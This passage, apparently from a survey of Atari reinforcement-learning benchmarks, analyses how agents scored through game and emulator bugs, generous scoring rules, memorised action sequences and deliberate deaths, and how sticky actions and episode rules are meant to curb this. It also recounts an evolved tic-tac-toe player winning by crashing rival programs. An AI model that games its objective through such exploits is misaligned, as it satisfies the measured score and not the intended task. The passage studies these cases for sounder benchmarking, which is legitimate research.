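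### Ending training episodes at the first lost life

Whether an agent can learn to give up lives for points depends partly on whether losing a life ends the episode, a setting researchers have argued about for years. When Mnih and colleagues trained DQN, they treated every lost life as the end of an episode, but in testing they let the agent play until game over. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, explain that this method adds artificial episode boundaries to the agent's replay memory, the stored past steps it learns from.

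At a lost life, the training procedure therefore drops the estimated value of the next situation from DQN's error, which leaves:

$$R_{t+1} - q(S_t, A_t)$$

In Road Runner, the points from replaying Level 1 would no longer count, so the agent would have no reason to die. The Krull agent's extra life would also be worth nothing. The incentive to repeat loops that don't involve death, such as the one in Bank Heist, would not change.

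*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) calls the setting essential for matching DQN's published performance. Many human players know from their first game that losing a life is bad, so the paper argues that it is reasonable to give the agent the same information. It adds that it is "difficult to imagine situations where the optimal policy would be to lose a ..."

In Road Runner, losing a life can help an agent, at least one that can't yet handle Level 2. Agents have also given up lives to their advantage in Q\*bert and Montezuma's Revenge. The boundary between lives is also artificial because the next life often continues from where the last one ended. In the same paper's Breakout example, a player who broke many bricks before losing a life starts the next one with fewer bricks left.

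Machado and colleagues concede that agents struggle to learn the significance of losing a life when episodes end only at game over. They still advise against ending episodes when a life is lost, because the benchmark is meant to test agents without game-specific information and because they doubt that the lives signal helps. Toromanoff and colleagues agree, and add that the signal gives agents an unfair advantage over those that train without it.

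Ending training episodes when the agent loses a life can hurt its performance. The evidence comes from Bellemare and colleagues' 2016 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked doors with very few rewards. With an exploration bonus and some randomness in the game, A3C averaged 143 points when episodes ended at a lost life and 1,127 when they didn't. The best scores were 500 and 3,600, respectively.

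These numbers are less reliable than they look, and the researchers call the finding anecdotal. For the version of the game without randomness, they report the same average, 273.70, with and without the lives signal, which may be a misprint. Their main results table also lists the 143 points under a heading that, according to the text, refers to training without the signal. The two averages can't both be right for the same setting.

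Castro and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in Dopamine, Google's software for training Atari agents. They changed only the rule for ending episodes and averaged five runs under each rule. The rule could dramatically change the reported scores, though it affected DQN less than its successors. Ending episodes when the agent lost a life helped in some of the simpler games. Dopamine still ends episodes at game over by default, although the published versions of DQN and the three later agents in the package all ended them at the loss of a life.

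An agent that scores worse with the lives signal may have lost either an exploit or a good strategy that involved dying. Castro and colleagues compared scores, which can't distinguish between the two.

Training until game over has a drawback in games that stay frozen after a lost life until the player presses a particular button. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent that hasn't learned to press it can stay stuck for a long time and fill its replay memory with useless steps. They think this is more likely when the agent can choose from all 18 actions, but they don't regard it as a bug. They think a general agent should be able to learn which button restarts the game.

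## Bugs in games and emulators that learning agents found

The loops in Krull and Bank Heist follow the games' rules. Other agents score because of a bug, which may be what happened in Elevator Action when the player survived its death animation. The bug can be in the cartridge, the emulator or the wrapper, and a video of the agent often doesn't show which.

The best-known case is Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and finishes a level by changing the colour of every cube. A player who hops off the edge normally loses a life. In February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues described two agents that had stopped trying to finish levels and scored in other ways.

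### How the Q\*bert agents learned

The team used the canonical evolution strategy, which in each round tries out 798 noisy copies of a network and moves its weights towards the 50 best. Let θ stand for the weights, εⱼ for the noise in the j-th best copy, and σ for the step size, which sets how strongly the noise changes the weights. The update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln j}{\sum_{k=1}^{50} (\ln 50.5 - \ln k)}$$

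w_j is the j-th best network's share of the update. The best network gets about 8.2 percent, the fiftieth gets 0.02 percent, and the top ten together get about half. These shares depend only on rank, so a network that comes first with a million points has no more influence than one that comes first by ten points. Each network plays just one episode per round, so a network that triggers a bug only occasionally can come first because of one lucky episode.

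Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose eight games of varying difficulty and did three training runs on each. The agent saw the last four pictures in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and always took the action that the network gave the highest value. In Q\*bert, each action lasted four frames. An episode ended at game over or after 25,000 actions (100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play). Each episode began with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, to vary the agent's starting situation.

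Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors. The final network then played 30 episodes without further learning, and the team reported the average and spread of the scores. For comparison, they trained agents in the same way with their own version of OpenAI's evolution strategy.

### Luring an enemy off the pyramid

The first agent collects some points at the beginning and then makes no attempt to complete the level. It waits until an enemy, a purple spring that chases the player, is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy jumps after it and dies, which earns the agent points. The agent then keeps repeating this.

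Published accounts disagree about why this doesn't use up the agent's lives. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life with each jump, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary methods, describes the trick as a known bug in which the game, for some reason, does not count the jump as a lost life.

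If the first explanation is right, the game works as programmed and the problem is a generous scoring rule, much as in Krull. If the second is right, the cartridge or the emulator has a bug. The first explanation would also make the behavior similar to what another agent in the same study did in Alien. That agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the spot where enemies appear so that it could collect the reward for killing each new one. It did not respond when the invincibility ran out.

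One reason to prefer the later account is that Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among its many co-authors, so it may be a correction made after looking at the agent again. However, the later paper doesn't mention the earlier explanation or who already knew about the bug.

The question should be easy to settle, because the game keeps the number of lives in memory. Someone could replay the agent's moves and see whether the number drops after each jump. The points earned in each round would also help, because the original explanation allows an endless loop only if each round earns at least as many points as the game requires for another extra life. If the game never deducts a life, any number of points will do. Neither paper reports such a check or the baiting agent's score.

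### The blinking platforms

The second agent completes the first level and then hops between platforms, seemingly at random. The game should advance to the second level, but instead the platforms start to blink and the score climbs rapidly, reaching nearly a million by the episode's time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000. They think the agent could have continued indefinitely, so its final score depends mostly on the time limit.

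The agent could not do this reliably. In 22 of its 30 test episodes it got a low score, although the network was the same and only the random wait at the start differed. This explains a strange entry in the results for Q\*bert, shown here as the average and standard deviation over 30 episodes:

| Training run | OpenAI's evolution strategy | Canonical evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
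| Second | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Third | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

A spread much larger than the average suggests two very different kinds of episode. Suppose that the 22 unsuccessful episodes all scored L points and the eight successful ones all scored H. The average and the standard deviation are then

$$\frac{22L + 8H}{30} = 263{,}242, \qquad (H-L)\sqrt{\frac{22}{30}\cdot\frac{8}{30}} = 433{,}050$$

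The solution is about 2,100 points for L and 981,000 for H. (The other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by 29 instead of 30, gives about 6,500 and 969,000.) Either value of H fits the description of scores close to a million. The agent therefore probably never scored anything near its average of 263,242 points in a single episode.

Comparing medians would also have changed the ranking of the two methods, putting the best agent trained with OpenAI's method first. That agent scored 12,775 points every time and probably beat the agent with the record average in roughly three out of four episodes.

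The scores in the table also suggest that the bug depends on precise timing. For the agent with the blinking platforms, a slightly later start made the difference between a few thousand points and nearly a million. Three of the six agents scored exactly the same in all 30 episodes despite the varying start times, as did all six agents that the team tested earlier in training.

After the equivalent of one hour of training, no tested network averaged more than 8,275 points, so the agent learned to trigger the bug only later. Only one of the three canonical runs in the table ended with an agent that triggered it.

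### Who knew about the Q\*bert bug, and where it is

In 2017, before this study, Machado and colleagues noted that Q\*bert has bugs that agents can exploit with perfect timing. They cited a personal communication from Ziyu Wang and didn't say what the bugs do. They mentioned the game to criticise the practice of starting each episode with a random wait. After the wait, the game still responds the same way to the same actions, so an agent can still learn to exploit the bug. The 2018 result supports their argument, since the agent succeeded in eight episodes despite the random wait.

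Lehman and colleagues call the blinking platforms a previously unknown bug. Machado and colleagues' footnote makes this slightly less certain, because Wang may have already seen it, though he may equally have meant the baiting trick or something else.

A later result suggests that the bug isn't specific to one evolution strategy. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) introduced Go-Explore, a method that stores promising situations in a game and returns to them to explore further. In its first phase, which searches for good sequences of actions, Go-Explore averaged 999,975 points in Q\*bert over five runs. The paper gives a human average of 13,455 and a best earlier result of 26,172 for agents tested with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous move. It doesn't describe how Go-Explore played Q\*bert, so this could be a different exploit. The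 search phase didn't use sticky actions, and Ecoffet and colleagues didn't train an agent to handle them in this game, so it's unclear whether the bug would still work if a few moves were mistimed.

The wrapper probably didn't cause the bug, because it only reads numbers from memory and can't make platforms blink or stop the game from advancing. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's own counter also shows the points and rolls over many times. That leaves the cartridge and the emulator as likely sources. Both papers call this a bug in the game, which is the more natural reading, but neither reports testing the same moves on a real console.

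Q\*bert's original developers can't settle the matter either. Lehman and colleagues, citing a 2018 news story in The Verge, say the developers were unaware of the bug even after people had played the game for decades. But they also note that these developers had worked on a different version. Q\*bert began as an arcade game, and the Atari cartridge is a separate program that need not share its bugs, so it is not surprising that the arcade game's developers hadn't heard of this one.

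### The reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and diamonds in underground chambers while avoiding traps. An agent that presses buttons at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, addressed this scarcity of rewards by letting an agent start practising from points along a recorded game.

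They recorded the game themselves, with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. It scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Training then went backwards through the recording:

1. The agent starts close to the end of the recorded game and learns to play the short remaining part.
2. Once it equals or beats the recorded score for that part in at least 20 percent of its attempts, the program moves the starting point a little earlier.
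3. This continues until the agent plays the whole game from the beginning.

A hypothetical cliff path of 20 steps shows why this helps. At each step, one action leads forward and the other leads over the edge, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that chooses at random needs about 2²⁰ attempts, or roughly a million, to get there. If it learns the last step first, then the last two, and so on, the effort grows only with the square of the path's length, which is 400 here.

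Throughout training, the agent was rewarded only for the game's score, not for imitating the recording, so it was free to find a better route. After about 50 billion frames, it scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, partly by picking up more diamonds than the humans had.

Salimans and Chen explain that the agent also used a key that had reappeared after enough time passed, which let the agent continue differently from the demonstration. They call this "a feature of the game that was unknown to us."

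On this account, the game put the key back after a while without the agent causing it, and the agent had learned a route that relied on the key's return. If the game's programmers intended keys to return, the agent was using a feature its trainers didn't know about, and there is no exploit or bug. If they did not, the fault is in the cartridge or the emulator. Waiting long enough on a real console to see whether the key returns would answer part of the question, but Salimans and Chen don't report trying this. The wrapper is again an unlikely cause, because the key was an object in the game that the agent could use.

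The score of 74,500 depended heavily on undisturbed play. When the researchers added sticky actions with a probability of 25 percent, the same agent averaged 10,000 points. With a 1 percent chance of a random action instead, it averaged 8,400. A random wait of up to 30 actions at the start made little difference, and most episodes still matched or beat the demonstration's score.

Mistimed jumps, rather than the key, may account for some or all of the missing 64,500 points, because they are deadly in this game and the agent had learned long stretches of play that left little room for them. Salimans and Chen cite anecdotal evidence that the same disturbances also lower human scores considerably, though less than the agent's. They don't report whether the agent still used the second key under sticky actions.

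We also don't know how often such an agent would discover the bug. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers could not measure how consistent the results were. OpenAI's blog post about the same agent, *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), adds that results varied substantially and some runs failed altogether.

### The last-life bug in Montezuma's Revenge

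In the same game, Ecoffet and colleagues found a bug that lowered their agent's score by stopping players on their last life from moving on to the next level. A careful player might never notice the bug, but one version of Go-Explore regularly ran out of spare lives before the end of a level.

This version, called policy-based Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached and the best known route to each. In Montezuma's Revenge, a place is a combination of level, room, rough position in the room and keys held. A neural network learns to reach a chosen place by following the stored route, and then explores from there. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching each intermediate stop and 3 for the last one, plus the game's own rewards, limited to between −2 and 2.

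Losing a life brings no penalty in this system, so the agent learned to die on purpose to get past a hazard or return to a room's entrance more quickly. As a result, it often reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no lives to spare, and the bug kept it there.

The paper attributes the sacrifices only to the missing penalty, but two other settings probably encouraged them. The first is the archive's rule for choosing between routes, which replaces a stored route to a place with a new one that scores higher or is shorter. The description of a place does not include the number of remaining lives, so a quick route that uses up every life can replace a slower one that keeps them.

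The second is the discount factor of 0.99 per step. If dying saves 50 steps, every later reward is worth 1/0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.65 times as much to the agent. An extra life has value only if the agent learns that it will need one later, and the treasure room may be hundreds of steps away.

Ecoffet and colleagues solved the problem by ending the episode at the first death, for this version of Go-Explore only. The agent could no longer use death as a shortcut, and it never reached the treasure room on the game's last life, which is what triggers the bug. With this rule, it averaged 97,728 points. They argue that the change avoids the bug without making the game easier, which seems right, since the agent has to get through the whole game without dying.

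But the change also rules out a strategy that would have been good without the bug, when an agent could have spent all its spare lives on shortcuts and still moved on to the next level. Fixing the bug would have left that strategy in place. The team fixed a different fault in the same game, which made the score roll over at a million, but they don't explain why they chose a workaround for this one.

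Their choice also goes against Machado and colleagues' advice to end episodes only at game over. In earlier experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, ending episodes at a lost life seemed to hurt an agent with an exploration bonus, but Go-Explore learns so differently that those results don't show whether it hurt here. Ecoffet and colleagues publish no scores for the policy-based version without the change. Another version of Go-Explore, which returns to stored situations by loading a saved emulator state, kept the normal rule. It still reached the end of the third level, so it must have found routes that left it with a life to spare.

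Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this behavior to the implementation of the game in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) and say that the original doesn't behave this way. If so, the bug is in the emulator or the wrapper, because the ALE runs the original game code. The wrapper is a plausible source because it determines when the game is over, and it could treat the end of a level as the end of the game when the player has no spare lives. One could test this by running the emulator past the supposed end and checking whether the next level appears. The diagnosis is more specific than for Q\*bert, but Ecoffet and colleagues don't say which part of the software is responsible or how they checked the original game.

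### Bugs that the developers could trace

The fault is much easier to find when the people who train the agents also control the game. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train a team of robots that evolve during play. Players can put up walls so that the robots learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls instead.

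NERO's developers traced the robots' wall-climbing to a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine they were using. After they fixed it, the robots walked around the walls. That change is better evidence about the cause than anyone has published for Q\*bert. The developers also had a clear reason to fix the bug, since climbing robots defeated the purpose of the walls. Researchers who use an old Atari game as a benchmark, however, have to decide whether to change a game that others have already used to compare their methods.

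A bug can also be in an opponent's program rather than in the game or its scoring software. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student entered a neural network trained by evolution, which won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. The other programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

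These stories show that the problem also occurs outside Atari games, but not how common it is. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. Evolved agents that found no bugs were unlikely to be included, as were bugs that raised a score by a few percent without causing anything odd on the screen.

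## Experiments on determinism and memorised action sequences

An Atari game in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) plays out the same way whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same actions. The timed bug in Q\*bert relies on this determinism, which also lets an agent score well with an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't depend on what happens on the screen. Several teams have tried to measure how much of an agent's score comes from memorising such a sequence, usually by adding a little randomness and seeing how far the score falls.

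### Why the same actions always produce the same game

The Atari 2600 has no built-in source of random numbers. According to Hausknecht and Stone's *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (2015), programmers commonly used a routine that stepped through a long series of random-looking numbers, always from the same starting point. The routine advanced once per frame, even on the title screen. People never wait exactly the same number of frames before starting, so each game was different. Other games used the player's moves as a source of randomness.

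Unlike a human player, a program can easily start on the same frame every time. According to Machado and colleagues, resetting the emulator can still leave different values in its timers and memory, but the ALE contains code that removes these differences. Every episode therefore begins in an identical state, and in almost all games the agent's actions determine everything that follows. The fault lies mostly in the benchmark software, because the cartridges' programmers relied on imprecise human timing and the ALE removed it.

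Determinism makes experiments repeatable, and planning programs can use it openly. *Classical Planning with Simulators* (Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner, 2015) lists the known starting state and the predictable effects of actions among the basic features of the planning problem. Determinism becomes misleading when researchers compare the score of a memorised sequence with that of an agent that has learned to react to the screen, as if both scores measured the same skill.

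### The Brute

To show how far memorisation can go, researchers built an algorithm called the Brute that does little else. It stores every game it has played in a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action together with the picture and reward that followed. A point in the tree stands for a whole history of play, so two routes to the same screen lead to two different points. As Machado and colleagues describe it, an episode goes like this:

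1. The Brute starts at the root. At each point it takes the action that has led to the highest total so far, except that it occasionally takes a random action instead.
2. A random action often leads to a point that isn't in the tree yet. All actions there are equally unknown, so the Brute plays at random until the episode ends.
3. It adds the new branch to the tree.
4. It goes back along the branch from the end to the root and updates the best known total at each point.

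Because the game is deterministic, one try is enough to learn exactly what an action does at a given point. If action a at history h brings reward r and leads to history h′, the update in step 4 is

$$\hat q(h,a) = r + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

Untried actions count as minus infinity, so the maximum covers only actions the Brute has tried.

Take an invented game with two moves, each either left or right. Suppose the Brute has played three episodes:

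| First move | Second move | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 10 |
| Left | Right | 30 |
| Right | Left | 20 |

The best total so far is 30 after starting left and 20 after starting right, so the Brute will now normally play left, then right. These totals are lower bounds, because the untried sequence of right, right might be worth 50. The Brute can try that sequence only through a random action.

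The Brute can try only a tiny fraction of the possible action sequences in a real game. Machado and colleagues let it choose among 18 actions every five frames for up to five minutes, which allows 18³⁶⁰⁰ sequences. Its 50 million frames of training cover only about 2,800 full-length episodes, so the Brute mostly tries small changes to the best sequence it has found. At a point it has visited 1,000 times, it takes a random action only about once in 1,400 visits (if the logarithm in the paper's formula is the natural one). Machado and colleagues think this works because individual actions have little effect in most Atari games, and the important thing is to pursue the right goal.

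According to Machado and colleagues, the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games when Bellemare and colleagues introduced it in 2015. An agent could therefore lead the benchmark without learning anything it could apply to a screen it had not seen. The Brute did less well in the 2017 tests, which followed a different procedure and included DQN. It won two of five games and lost badly in Freeway, scoring 1.1 points against about 32 for its rivals. In Freeway, the player has to cross a busy road, and an agent that starts with random moves probably gets across too rarely to have a good sequence to build on.

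### Memorisation in other agents

A neural network that takes the screen as input can also end up with a memorised sequence. If the network always chooses the same action for the same picture, and the game always shows the same pictures in response, every episode is identical. Its score therefore doesn't measure whether it could handle a slightly different situation.

Hausknecht and Stone tested this with two kinds of evolved agents on 61 games. The memorising agent had evolved in deterministic games. The randomised agent had evolved in the same games with a 0.5 percent chance of a random action on each frame, which means one about every three seconds. They then tested both with three types of randomness:

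- Waiting for up to 499 steps before the start changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero anyway. But it also hurt the randomised agent considerably.
- Replacing some actions with random ones ruined the memorising agent's performance, even at a rate of 0.5 percent.
- Repeating the previous action at random was just as damaging to the memorising agent and had very little effect on the randomised one.

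This is good evidence that the memorising agent's scores depended on determinism, because only the test changed. The randomised agent scored lower in the deterministic games, so an ordinary comparison would have favoured the more fragile agent. Hausknecht and Stone evaluated each game only once per setting and reported combined results, so we can't see which games were most affected. The memorising agent came from the same neuroevolution study as the endless loops in Krull and Elevator Action. It is unclear whether those loops would still work under the same test.

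Memorising actions raised one system's Ms. Pac-Man score about 40-fold. The researcher Alex Irpan describes the Hybrid Reward Architecture, a 2017 system by van Seijen and colleagues. It saved its actions each time it completed a level and replayed them whenever it reached that level again. It scored a million points with this replay trick and about 25,000 without it. The human high score was 266,330.

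The evidence from frame skipping, in which the agent repeats each action for several frames, is more ambiguous. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, evolved agents for six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames. In Seaquest, the longest skip worked best, although the agent could not react for three seconds at a time. Episodes lasted at most 50,000 frames, so the agent made fewer than 280 decisions in each, yet it averaged 2,258 points over five runs, more than the 1,705 listed for an early DQN.

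Machado and colleagues cite this study as a demonstration that agents can reach top scores by memorising action sequences. This is plausible, because moving blindly for three seconds is much safer if the enemies always do the same thing. The scoring also favoured lucky sequences, because each run counted the best single episode so far. But Braylan and colleagues never mention memorisation. They suggest that long skips help an agent connect actions with distant consequences and try a wider range of behaviour. They also point out that long skips rule out strategies that depend on superhuman reflexes, such as those earlier neuroevolution agents had found in Kung-Fu Master and Beam Rider. Separating these explanations would require repeating the experiment with some randomness in the game. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also treats long skips as beneficial and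 mentions success with skips as high as 180 frames.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the standard way to discourage memorisation. On each frame, the game repeats the previous action with a fixed probability ς, called the stickiness:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here a is the agent's choice and A_t is the action the game carries out. The recommended stickiness is 0.25.

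Suppose an agent switches from moving left to moving right and keeps choosing right. The switch comes k frames late if the game repeats the old action k times in a row, with probability ς each time, and then carries out the new one, with probability 1 − ς. The probability of a delay of exactly k frames is therefore

$$P(k) = \varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$$

The 2017 version of the paper swaps ς and 1 − ς, printing the formula as (1 − ς)ᵏς. With a stickiness of 0.25, only a quarter of switches would then happen on time, but the same page correctly gives the chance of a delay as 25 percent.

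A player who reacts to the screen will rarely notice the delay or a lost action. When ς = 0.25, the delay averages ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame, which is about 6 milliseconds. If an agent chooses a new action every five frames, each choice has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never taking effect.

For a memorised sequence, however, the delays add up. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the probability that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. On average, the first late change is the fourth. A delay has no effect when the action stays the same, so the number of changes matters more than the length of the sequence.

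A sequence may still work if some of its moves are slightly late. This table shows how much tolerance helps, assuming that the changes are far enough apart for one delay not to run into the next:

| Longest delay that does no harm | One change is in time | All 20 changes are in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 frames | 75% | 0.3% |
| 1 frame | 93.8% | 28% |
| 2 frames | 98.4% | 73% |
| 3 frames | 99.6% | 92% |

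Sticky actions penalise reliance on exact timing, but a memorised sequence with a timing margin of three frames would usually still work. That margin may be hard to achieve in practice because some games use the player's moves to generate random numbers, so an otherwise harmless delay can change what the enemies do next.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning methods on five games, with and without sticky actions. One was DQN. The other was Sarsa, an older method that estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of features of the picture, in this case the relative positions of coloured shapes. These are the average scores over the last 100 episodes of training:

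| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62 and 100 percent of its score, while DQN never lost more than 11 percent. The Brute lost so much because, as soon as a delay produces an unfamiliar picture, it is on a branch of its tree that it has never visited and starts choosing actions at random.

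Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's scores fell substantially. That is fair, though Sarsa lost almost a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders. With 24 runs per setting, those drops are too large to be chance. Either Sarsa had relied on determinism a little or sticky actions make these games slightly harder, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The experiment also doesn't rule out memorisation by DQN. Each agent was scored under the same conditions it trained in, so the table shows that DQN can learn with sticky actions, but not how an agent trained without them would perform if they were added later. Salimans and Chen's Montezuma's Revenge agent lost most of its score in that kind of test. A similar drop seems less likely for DQN. Even in the deterministic setting, it took a random action one percent of the time, or about 36 times in a full five-minute episode,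 which makes it hard to rely on one exact sequence.

Castro and colleagues later compared DQN with Rainbow, one of its successors, and found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both. Rainbow still outperformed DQN when both used sticky actions.

### Policies that hold down one action

The simplest open-loop policy repeats one action throughout the episode. Because the action never changes, sticky actions have no effect on the policy after the first moments. Hausknecht and Stone mention this exception in a footnote, but it matters in some games. Kelly and Heywood, whose Tangled Program Graphs method evolves small programs to play games, noted that holding a single action in Centipede earns 12,890 points.

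That result would be respectable for a learning agent. In the 2017 tests with sticky actions, DQN averaged 2,839 points in Centipede after 200 million frames. Sarsa reached 15,600 after 100 million frames and then fell to 1,189. Ecoffet and colleagues give an average human score of 12,017. These comparisons are rough because the time limits may differ, but they suggest that an agent could beat the average human in Centipede without reacting to anything on the screen.

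Repeating one action for a whole episode isn't necessarily an exploit, since a person could do the same. But a score earned this way is little evidence that the agent can react to the game. A researcher could check whether one repeated action matches an agent's score by running each of the 18 actions for a whole episode, then publish the best result next to the agent's. In a deterministic game, that would take 18 episodes, far fewer than it takes to train an agent.

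### Other ways to add randomness

Before sticky actions, researchers had tried several other ways to stop agents from memorising a game. Machado and colleagues list the advantages and drawbacks of each, and the table combines their points with the results above:

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 idle steps at the start | Replaying one fixed sequence from the first frame | The game stays deterministic afterwards, and there are at most 31 openings to memorise |
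| Starting from points in recorded human games | Replaying one sequence, or succeeding in only one kind of situation | The game stays deterministic afterwards, and scores from different starting points aren't comparable |
| Replacing some actions with random ones | Long sequences that need every move | A good player can die through no fault of its own |
| Repeating each action for a random number of frames | Sequences that depend on exact timing | Every new action still takes effect at once, and the agent can't react until the repeats end |
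| Sticky actions | Sequences that depend on exact timing | Holding one action, or a sequence with enough margin for delays |

Changing only the start of the game is the least intrusive choice because the agent keeps full control of its actions. But according to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still perform well with this change, and idle steps have no effect in Freeway. Hausknecht and Stone did see an effect in Freeway, but they waited up to 499 steps, which may explain the difference.

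Another problem with starting points from human games is that somebody has to choose them. In Pong, for example, a player can score 21 points in a full game but fewer from a position late in the match. Two papers that use different starting points can therefore report different scores for equally good agents.

Random actions are most harmful in games where one wrong move is fatal. In Q\*bert, a single random hop can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can reduce this risk. If it is about to land next to the edge, it can choose to do nothing, and the previous action will probably have stopped by the time it lands. A random delay that the agent couldn't cancel would be more dangerous, because the previous action would continue until the delay was over.

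Random frame skips are the method most similar to sticky actions. OpenAI used them in Gym, its software for training agents. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) explains that Gym-style skips choose among three lengths with equal probability, whereas a sticky action could in theory repeat for any number of frames. Random skips also complicate discounting, since the same number of decisions can cover different amounts of game time.

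Researchers could also get randomness from outside the emulator. Machado and colleagues consider running games in real time, where communication delays vary, but this makes results harder to reproduce on other computers. Hausknecht and Stone suggest two-player games, in which the opponent would provide the randomness. That would work only if the opponent didn't always play the same way.

### The Go-Explore dispute

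In November 2018, a team at Uber AI Labs started an argument about whether an agent may use determinism during training if its final test includes randomness. Stanley and Clune (2018) announced in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that the algorithm averaged 469,209 points when it was given information about the game, such as the player's position and the number of keys held. Without that information, it averaged 35,410. The best earlier agent had averaged 11,347.

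In its first phase, Go-Explore returned to earlier places by loading saved emulator states and explored from there with random actions. This produced a sequence of actions that failed if the game changed even slightly. In the second phase, a neural network learned from several such sequences, using a modified version of a method that Salimans and Chen developed for learning from human demonstrations. In both training and the final test, games began with up to 30 idle steps.

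Stanley and Clune described determinism as "an ally". They argued that simulators can nearly always run deterministically, so researchers might as well find a solution that way and make it robust afterwards. They didn't consider loading saved states essential, because the program could instead replay its actions from the start. But replaying also requires determinism, and the program solved the first level 45 times faster by loading states.

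Irpan published his objections the same day. He first objected that the comparison was unfair, because the earlier record was set in a test with sticky actions and Uber's was not, but he thought this would be easy to fix. He was more concerned about training, because an agent that can return to any saved state has an enormous advantage over one that must start every game from the beginning. Many real problems don't let an agent return to a saved state.

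He also doubted that every deterministic solution can be made robust, and gave the example of an archer who can shoot at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the archer should always aim at the tiny bullseye. Suppose, to use invented figures, that in strong wind the archer hits the tiny bullseye 10 percent of the time and the wide one 80 percent of the time. A shot at the tiny bullseye is then worth 10 points on average, and a shot at the wide one 40. An agent trained on a demonstration recorded without wind would learn to aim at the wrong target. The second phase could also stall, because Salimans and Chen's method moves training on only when the agent matches the demonstration's score often enough.

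The disagreement was partly about what counts as solving a benchmark. For chess or Go, Irpan accepted any method that reaches human level. But he saw most reinforcement learning benchmarks as tests in which researchers deliberately withhold information so that the method might work elsewhere. He granted that Uber had solved Montezuma's Revenge under some definition of the benchmark, though not the one he wanted to see solved.

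In a note added on December 3, the Uber team considered separately whether the finished agent must cope with randomness and whether the learning algorithm must also cope with it during training. They began by agreeing with their critics about the finished agent.

In their later paper, Ecoffet and colleagues answered the objection about testing by adding sticky actions to the second phase and to the final test in 11 difficult games. When given information about the game, Go-Explore averaged 1,731,645 points in Montezuma's Revenge, well above the 2018 result despite the harder test. They also discounted a rival system's above-human scores in all Atari games because its tests had been mostly deterministic.

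The same results suggest that the archery problem is real but not serious enough to defeat the method in these games. When the method had no special information about the games, the final network scored higher with sticky actions than the original sequences had without them in seven of the 11 games. It tied in Freeway and did worse in three. The largest loss was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588 points, as one would expect if some of the original moves required too much precision. But the network learned from ten separate searches and could improve on them, so these figures don't isolate the effect of sticky actions.

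The Go-Explore team showed that determinism helps in training but isn't necessary. The policy-based version of Go-Explore returns to earlier places by playing, so it can handle randomness from the start. This addresses Irpan's concern about problems where nobody can load a saved state. The original comparison is still unfair, because the version that loads states has an advantage that most of its competitors lack.

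Ecoffet and colleagues ran the second phase only for the 11 difficult games because it took a lot of computation. In the other 44 games, Go-Explore's above-human scores, including the one in Q\*bert, come from fixed sequences of actions that nobody has shown to work with sticky actions.

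## Experiments on clipping and rescaling the score

Sticky actions change how the game responds to an agent. Other experiments leave the game unchanged but clip or rescale the reward before the agent learns from it. This matters for exploits because an agent trained on altered rewards may prefer a way of playing that earns few points in the actual game.

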